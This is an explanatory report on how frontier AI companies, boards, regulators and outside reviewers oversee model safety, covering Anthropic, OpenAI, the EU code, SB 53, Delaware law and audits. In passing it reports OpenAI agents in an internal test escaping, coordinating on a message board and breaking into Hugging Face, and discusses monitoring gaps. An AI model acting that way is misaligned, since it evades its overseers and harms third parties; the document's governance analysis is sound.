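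Anthropic had narrowed this definition in July. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if AI is greatly speeding up research but other causes are slowing it down by as much. The company said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been hard to apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the dangers of its models and included Claude's review of one of the risk assessments.

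In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR was free to say whether Anthropic had done so.

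Five days after that review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's amended share prospectus, which says the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what Anthropic had seen in current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

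Meeting the threshold triggers fairly little under the policy. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, to run ambitious security research, and to publish Risk Reports with outside review. The policy's much stricter measures, such as security that can stop the best-resourced attackers, are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone. The firmest duty to have an outside review applies to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has itself crossed the threshold, so the duty may not yet apply if no single model has.

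### Who signs, and when the directors hear

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves Risk Reports jointly with the chief executive, reviews major contracts, makes sure the safety policy has enough resources, and interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. On paper, this is a stronger position than any on OpenAI's SAG, which only gives advice.

The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The natural reading is that both must sign before the plan can go ahead, which would give the officer a veto. But the policy doesn't specify who can appoint or dismiss the officer. A determined chief executive with that power could replace the officer with someone more agreeable, though it would be hard to do so quietly.

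| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Safety staff, then the SAG | In-house experts, with criticism from colleagues |
| Who recommends | The SAG | No separate body |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can the chief executive overrule safety advice? | Yes, alone | Yes, if the officer agrees |
| What goes on record | The SAG's reasoning, and a justification for accepting the risk | Why the benefits justify the risk, and colleagues' criticism |
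| When the directors hear | No set time | Promptly after approval, or before it if marginal risk plays a major role |

Neither company requires the decision-maker to answer each objection. Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust at least receive the objections along with the decision, and any decision that needs the board's approval also needs the trust's. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, which makes it harder to give the directors a flattering version.

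The weak point is timing, because Anthropic can start using a new model internally between two Risk Reports. If the company concludes that the model is significantly more dangerous than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must explain how the company made the decision to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. These rules help the company learn from mistakes, but the directors may first read about a model after staff have been using it for weeks. That could be too late, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only three days after their new message board appeared.

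Securities law may have done more than the safety policy to inform Anthropic's directors in November. American directors can be personally liable for material errors in a share prospectus. That gave the board a strong reason to ask about the sentence on the threshold before the company filed the prospectus, and the safety policy gave them no comparable reason.

### The commitment Anthropic dropped

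Until February 2026 Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. This gave its safety staff a rule they could cite, though the promise was never quite absolute. Under the May 2025 version, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

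Version 3.0 replaced that promise with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

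Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrower cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. Anthropic may well have had such a model, or been about to have one, in November, when it expected future models to cross the threshold. But there was almost certainly no clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow, because OpenAI was so close behind. Neither promise applies in an ordinary race, where several companies are near the front and not all of them are careful.

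The reasoning is sound for one company but works badly if every company adopts it. Suppose five companies each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year. The total chance is about 4.9%. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would only reduce it to 3.9%, so all five continue, and together they are responsible for the whole 4.9%. Before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues had similarly warned that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. OpenAI's framework has a similar but stricter clause. The company can lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly discloses the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

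Anthropic can reply that a promise it would break under pressure is worth little, and that it is more honest to say so in advance. It must also acknowledge in its new reports when the industry's risk is high. GovAI sees some value in this, because Anthropic can now signal that the danger is unacceptable even while it goes ahead. That may help lawmakers, but it is less help to a safety researcher inside the company who wants to stop a training run.

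This wasn't the first rule Anthropic relaxed after finding it hard to keep. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that the short deadline had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, and the three-day delay did no harm. But safety staff will notice if rules tend to change when they become inconvenient.

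Anthropic could still pause development after the change. In April it clarified that it remained free to do so whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it delayed its next model though no rule required it to. But if the chief executive doesn't want to stop, safety staff can no longer argue that the company promised to. They have to persuade two people that stopping is worth it even though competitors will continue.

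### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers have published less about who decides. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed the general release of a model with a dangerous capability only after the appropriate governance body had accepted the argument for its safety. Microsoft's 2025 framework gave the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme or their delegates. Meta's left approval to senior leaders, and xAI's referred to designated owners for particular risks. The companies may have changed these arrangements since.

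None of these descriptions makes clear whether the chief executive can overrule the people who advise against a release, though in practice the chief executive probably can at all four companies. If a company doesn't say so, its safety staff have to find out during a dispute.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure such gaps. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of the 780 scores came with supporting quotations and a suggestion for improvement.

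Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75% in that area, the highest such score among the four areas and 55 points above the governance median.

That gap is the study's most useful result for anyone designing reporting lines. A company may not know how to measure the chance that a model escapes human control, but it knows how to appoint a risk officer. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit.

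The scores have serious limits, several of which the study acknowledges. They measure what companies have written, so a company could raise its score by publishing promises it doesn't keep. They mostly record whether a commitment exists, rather than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, who might weigh the criteria differently from a regulator or an engineer. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct more broadly, with 33 indicators in six areas, but covers the frameworks in less detail.

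The study also dates from 2025, so it rated Anthropic's policy before the company dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's rules before the second framework. Anthropic's score for "risk governance" could easily have risen in 2026 because the new version of its policy gives more people access to the reports, even though the company removed the rule that most constrained its leaders.

### The European code

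The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter sets out who should do what in more detail than any other official text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

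The chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts. A company is presumed to comply if it assigns them roughly as follows.

1. **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body.
2. **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
3. **Support and monitoring** goes to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
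4. **Assurance**, which means checking that the whole system works, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the overseers.

The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The chapter calls for a healthy risk culture, in which leaders set an example and staff can challenge decisions.

The third part is the most demanding for AI companies. A head of safety who reports to the head of research can still meet it if the company treats that person as a senior executive in their own right, but the arrangement does not fit the code well. An officer who is also chief science officer, as Jared Kaplan was at Anthropic, seems to fall outside the presumption, although a company can try to show that it complies in some other way.

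OpenAI's public answer to the code gives little detail. Its second framework assigns European oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that supplies its models in the EU, and names nobody for the other three parts. The full version that OpenAI gives to European regulators may include more. A subsidiary's board is an odd choice of overseer because the parent company normally appoints it, so its directors would find it hard to stop a launch that the parent's chief executive wanted.

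### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law lets the company choose its own governance practices, so a framework that has the chief executive decide everything alone, without hearing from anyone, could comply as long as the company disclosed that arrangement and followed it.

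The law is more specific about what companies must tell the state. Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law requires companies to tell directors much less, apart from updates on what employees report through a confidential channel. A state official could therefore learn about a dangerous internal model before an outside director does.

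| Rule | In force | Largest penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine only four months old |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | California's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws |
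| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None possible yet |

Only the European penalty is likely to worry a chief executive financially. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% penalty is $600 million, while a $1 million penalty would barely cover one senior researcher's pay. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework under SB 53. Vague wording therefore makes a framework easier to follow and a violation harder to prove. The division between voluntary and legal documents is also unclear, since Anthropic and OpenAI both say they address SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks.

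The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of these rules, but California sued OpenAI under older laws. SB 53's definitions may be one reason. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test that got out of hand meets those conditions.

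New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but New York's gives them 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California's. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. The 72-hour deadline could change what happens inside a company more than the fines do. Someone senior has to approve a report to a regulator, so the people who find a problem have three days to reach an executive who can sign it.

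## How can a board learn what the chief executive does not tell it?

New York's 72-hour deadline may bring a finding to a senior executive, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the directors. Most directors are part-time, and the people they supervise write most of what they read. The board can miss a danger even if nobody lies, because management must leave nearly everything out of the board's papers and naturally leaves out what it considers unimportant.

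Directors can't solve this problem by reading more. If five members of a safety committee each give it 200 hours a year, their total of 1,000 hours is about what one half-time employee works. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's governance, points out that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At a minute each, these would take nearly 1,170 hours to read, more than the committee has in a year. Somebody has to choose what the directors see, and the most they can do is make sure that person isn't always the chief executive.

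### Six remedies

| Remedy | What the directors gain | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee without the chief executive | They can discuss bad news without the person it concerns | Management still writes the briefings |
| Private meetings with safety staff | They hear answers that no manager has edited | Staff whose manager sets their pay may hold back |
| Fixed reports | They get the same facts every time, flattering or not | Staff can fill in every line and miss a new kind of danger |
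| The board's own staff | Someone has time to read the evidence | Management controls the staff's access or budget |
| Internal audit | They learn whether controls work in practice | The audit plan leaves out the danger that matters |
| Outside reviewers | They hear from people with no career at the company | The company decides what reviewers see and publish |

Private meetings between the head of safety and the directors work best on a fixed timetable, such as every quarter, because the chief executive then can't infer from a meeting that something is wrong. If they meet only on request, asking for a meeting amounts to an accusation, and a head of safety with a mild worry will probably wait. The directors don't need much technical knowledge to start. They can ask what the safety staff requested and didn't get, and whose advice the chief executive has overruled since the last meeting.

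Reports with fixed headings make it riskier for a chief executive to leave something out, provided that the board chooses the headings. An AI company's report might list every requirement still unanswered after its deadline, every risk acceptance in force, and every test or training run without automated monitoring. Leaving an overruled recommendation out of an ordinary briefing is a matter of judgement, but writing "none" under a heading for overruled recommendations is a false statement that a director can check. In the spring of 2026, a list of unmonitored tests would have shown OpenAI's directors that nobody was monitoring the hacking tests, though they would still have had to see why that mattered.

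### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, and the committee spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards. It was hardly independent at first. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and five of his senior staff also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security (OpenAI, 2024). These staff knew far more about the models than the outside directors did, but they would have had to criticise their own work in front of Altman.

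After that review, the board reconstituted the committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and kept his seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it receives regular reports on models before and after launch. Together with the full board, it can delay a release. It also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, although OpenAI did not specify whether managers are present.

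The attorneys general of California and Delaware backed these powers in October 2025, in agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now controls a for-profit public benefit corporation. The SSC, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can require safety measures, including halting a release. When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend all the corporation's board meetings and see what it receives about safety. In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he said the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had, but OpenAI would now have to answer to the two attorneys general if it took that authority away.

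In the same interview Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release. In May 2026 he testified under oath, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many of its requests for more data had also ended up delaying a model. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee does real work. But outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why, so they can't tell whether management has had to accept a hard decision from it.

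The delays Kolter described all concerned releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The SSC's remit also covers development. A release comes to the committee on a known date with test results, but the committee will hear about a training run that starts to go wrong in May only if somebody decides to tell it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked in September for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the incidents.

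### What the critics say is missing

The main structural complaint in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review was that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. A director might support a launch date in one role and then have to decide in the other whether to stop the launch. The advantage of the overlap is that directors on both boards hear the corporation's plans firsthand. Someone who sits only on the nonprofit's board is more independent but could easily know less, so Kolter's right to attend the corporation's board meetings matters.

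The coalition also objected to the directors' business ties. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreements' first year, adds that D'Angelo holds equity in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. None of this shows that a director has put money before safety, but financial interests other than stockholders' could also influence a decision.

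The lack of staff is probably a bigger problem than either. The restructuring agreements require the corporation to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full time on overseeing the corporation, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have been thinking about oversight. The SSC may get help from the corporation's employees, but those employees would be checking the work of people who can promote them.

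Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who signed the coalition's review, had identified the same test a year earlier, when he told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff.

### What has changed since September 2026

On 9 September OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Christiano helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and worked at OpenAI until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also asked the world to judge companies by "externally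 verifiable behavior and results", a standard that would also be sensible for the SSC.

Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met a requirement to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. Christiano may still matter more to the flow of information than the small number of separate directors would imply. He can read a technical safety argument and notice what is missing, and a worried researcher now knows of a director who will understand the concern without a manager explaining it. But he works only part-time as a director, and the scorecard continued to question whether the committee had enough staff.

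The corporation must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has issued it since. The coalition wanted the report to disclose when the SSC had used its powers, what staff and money the committee had, and how it had learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could disclose all of this in a page without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

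### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to make its board independent by changing who chooses the directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of them. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats before the share offering. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, held two, and an investors' representative held one. The trust was entitled to choose the other four directors. It had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and one seat was vacant.

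The vacancy was enough to cancel the trust's majority because the chief executive could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted one way and the remaining three the other, Amodei's side would have won.

The trust kept its main power in the share offering, but the founders also gained a good deal of power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of directors. The seven founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees receive another class of shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects the company from impatient investors, but it also lets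 executives overrule the trust that is supposed to restrain them if they persuade employees to side with them.

Anthropic's trust appoints some of the company's directors, but appointing them doesn't keep them informed. Directors receive colleagues' objections with each Risk Report, but for everything else the trust's appointees depend on management as much as the other directors do. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and is also the company's president, so she can't easily lead a private discussion of what management has left out. The board would need an independent director to do that. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees may demand documents or interview staff.

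Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The three directors it chose are mostly known for running large companies. That experience should help them recognise an evasive answer, but a director with Christiano's background would be more likely to know what to ask.

### What Delaware law requires of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit corporation are both incorporated in Delaware. Courts there rarely punish directors for an unwise decision, but they do expect directors to try to stay informed. The leading case, *In re Caremark* (1996), concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure the company has a system for bringing them important information.

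In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court turned this into a two-part test. Directors breach their duty if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Under either part, a plaintiff has to show not just carelessness but bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

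For two decades almost no plaintiff could meet this standard. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The complaint alleged that managers had received worrying test results for years, while the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals and government inspections, and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, because food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and the board itself has to make an effort to oversee it.

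A court would probably treat model safety as mission critical for a company that makes little besides models, though no court has yet had to decide the question.

### Boeing

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. On 10 March 2019 the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing 157 more. Shareholders obtained a large collection of Boeing's internal documents and sued its directors.

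Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled on the Boeing directors' request to dismiss the case in September 2021. At that stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so her account had not been tested at trial. According to that account, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board had no regular time for safety, and employees' safety complaints had no established route to it. Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the directors, but only when they chose to, and they concentrated on production and sales.

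Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors after the first crash that the 737 MAX was safe. The board's first call about the crash took place almost four weeks after it, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the board decided to put off an internal investigation while regulators did theirs. A second 737 MAX crashed the following month. The directors did not create a committee to examine aircraft safety until after the second crash. It became permanent later that year.

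The directors argued that they had overseen risk through the audit committee and received regular updates on the 737 MAX. Zurn let the case against them proceed on both parts of the test. She reasoned that reports made at management's discretion are not a system of board oversight, and that the first crash was a warning the directors had seen and knowingly failed to pursue. The directors settled without admitting wrongdoing. Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with safety experience and an ombudsman for some of its employees.

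Boeing's directors had all the formal powers they needed, and in November 2018 any of them could have asked to hear from the engineers who designed MCAS without Muilenburg in the room. But the chief executive's account was the convenient one, and no other account was due to reach them. OpenAI's board would pass the first part of the test more easily because it has the SSC. The second part would depend on what the directors knew about the escapes of May and June 2026 and what they then did.

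### The duty to report upward

Delaware's courts have extended the duty to executives. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster let shareholders pursue a claim that David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company, and to report serious warning signs upward.

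If a manager asks for a softer memo, a head of safety could cite this ruling and point out that an officer who knowingly fails to report or act on a grave warning may be personally liable. The ruling may not cover someone in Saachi Jain's position, three levels below Altman, because not every senior employee is legally an officer. The case also shows that responding to a problem can protect directors. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had acted once they learned of the problem.

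Claims like these remain very hard to win. Allen called the theory behind them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and judges dismiss most of them early. Some of the obstacles are worse for AI. Only shareholders can bring the claim, on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company, so a firm like Hugging Face would gain nothing. Delaware's courts are also much less willing to hold directors responsible for taking a legal business risk than for letting the company break the law, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal. California's SB 53 could help plaintiffs because a company that breaks its own official safety framework now breaks the law.

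Evidence has also become harder to get. Zurn could infer that Boeing's board hadn't discussed safety because minutes that should have mentioned it did not. Since 2025, Delaware has mostly limited shareholders' requests to formal board papers, rather than emails like those that helped the Boeing plaintiffs.

The law is therefore more useful for persuading directors than for punishing them. A company's lawyers can tell directors that a standing safety report is the cheapest protection against a claim of this kind. But the directors may then want only enough reporting to satisfy a judge.

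### Internal audit

A safety committee can receive reports without knowing whether they are accurate. An internal audit unit's job is to check them. Schuett proposed such a unit for AI companies in 2023, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design. In this design, a chief audit executive who reports to the board identifies the company's largest risks and proposes a plan of reviews. The board approves the plan, and the auditors report back to the board.

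Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Audits of models check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what a model can do and whether filters withstand attack. They provide the most direct evidence, but they go out of date fast, need scarce specialists and can delay a launch. Audits of systems cover areas such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Audits of governance examine who may make decisions, how warnings are passed on and who can override a safeguard. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date because governance structures seldom change. That may be true of most companies, but OpenAI changed its safety reporting lines in March 2026 and twice in July.

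A governance audit at an AI company could be simple. An auditor might pick 20 safety alerts from the past quarter and use the company's records to trace who saw each one, whom they told and what response they got. If six of the 20 alerts went no further than the first person who saw them, the board would learn something that no manager had known to report. An auditor who did this at OpenAI in early June 2026 might have come across the team that had found the agents' message board.

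The unit's staff could be employees, outsiders or both. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. An insider can see the most sensitive material and knows where to look, while outsiders add technical skill and credibility. The frequency of audits should depend on the subject. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could be released between annual audits of models. An annual review would be more reasonable for decision rights.

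Auditors' access is the hardest part to settle. Auditors can begin with organisation charts and policies, but to find out what happens in practice they need interviews, incident records and sometimes code and logs. Each extra person with that access increases the risk that secrets will leak. The safeguards suggested in the design are different levels of access for different auditors, time limits, or a secure room from which auditors can't take copies.

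No published evidence shows how well internal audit works at an AI company, and Boeing's experience is a reason for caution. The New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists, including Boeing, to have an internal audit function, yet Boeing's directors still had to take Muilenburg's word about MCAS. If a board leaves the company's main danger out of the audit plan, it will not learn about that danger from the audits, however thorough they are otherwise.

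### What an outside reader can add

In October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review is a good example of what a board can miss when it reads only management's conclusion, even though the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their review relatively lightweight.

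Anthropic concluded in a report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

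A director needs to know why each document rates the risk as "low", because the reason matters for the next decision. A director who saw only the ratings would think that the reviewers had confirmed the company's view. If the safeguards work, some of their protection should carry over to the next model, but if the risk is low only because the model is too weak to be dangerous, that protection disappears as the company improves the model. After reading the review, a director would have good grounds to ask for a new argument that the risk is low before each more capable model, and to ask what Anthropic was doing about its monitoring.

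Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Anthropic then gave METR much closer access. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

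METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the published evidence was no more complete. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Such cuts weaken a review for the public, but they needn't weaken it for the directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets and can ask for the full version.

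OpenAI's outside reviewers have narrower access. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, for what it calls embedded assessments. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six who would spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

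Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may also publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A company has good reasons to control who learns its secrets. But in May 2026 only one team knew the most important fact about OpenAI's agents, and a reviewer who mostly meets approved people will have trouble finding the next team that knows something so important.

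Some critics doubt that reviewers like these are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an accountant. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* do at least include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

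The October review is some evidence against the charge, since a reviewer eager to please is unlikely to have told the public that Anthropic's safety argument was inadequate. But Gyges is right about authority. METR can't stop anything at Anthropic, and management could decline to invite it back. Directors can fix part of this by hiring the reviewers themselves. At American public companies, the board's audit committee, not the chief executive, appoints the outside accountants and receives their reports. Anthropic's trust already has some control over outside reviews. The board could go further by deciding what the reviewers examine and meeting them without management present.

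## What can employees do when the internal line fails?

Even directors who hire their own reviewers will miss some of what their company's engineers know. If an engineer finds a danger and their manager won't report it, the engineer can try another executive, an anonymous internal channel, a director, a regulator or the public, or can resign. The further the engineer goes from the manager, the less likely it is that the recipient can fix the problem that week, and the more the engineer usually suffers for reporting it.

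| Route | Who learns the reporter's name | Who must answer | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another executive | The executive, and soon probably the manager | Nobody, unless company policy requires it | California law, for some reports |
| Anonymous internal channel | Nobody, unless the details give it away | The company, every month | California's SB 53, for some safety staff |
| Director | The director | Nobody by statute, though ignoring a grave warning can breach a director's duty | Probably the same as for an executive |
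| Regulator | Officials, if the reporter gives a name | In the EU, national authorities; in California, nobody | SB 53, or the EU's whistleblower directive |
| Public | Everyone, or one journalist | Nobody | Very little in the US; conditional in the EU |
| Resignation | Everyone | Nobody | Depends mostly on the contract |

### Another executive

Going to a different executive is quick and works best when that person's targets don't depend on the project. Mira Murati did something similar when she checked Altman's claim with OpenAI's top lawyer. The employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring apparently bypassed their managers too, and were told the tests had to keep to the release schedule.

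SB 53 has protected some reports of this kind since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a problem to a person with authority over them, or to a covered colleague who can investigate or correct it. The report must concern a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. If they sue and show that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

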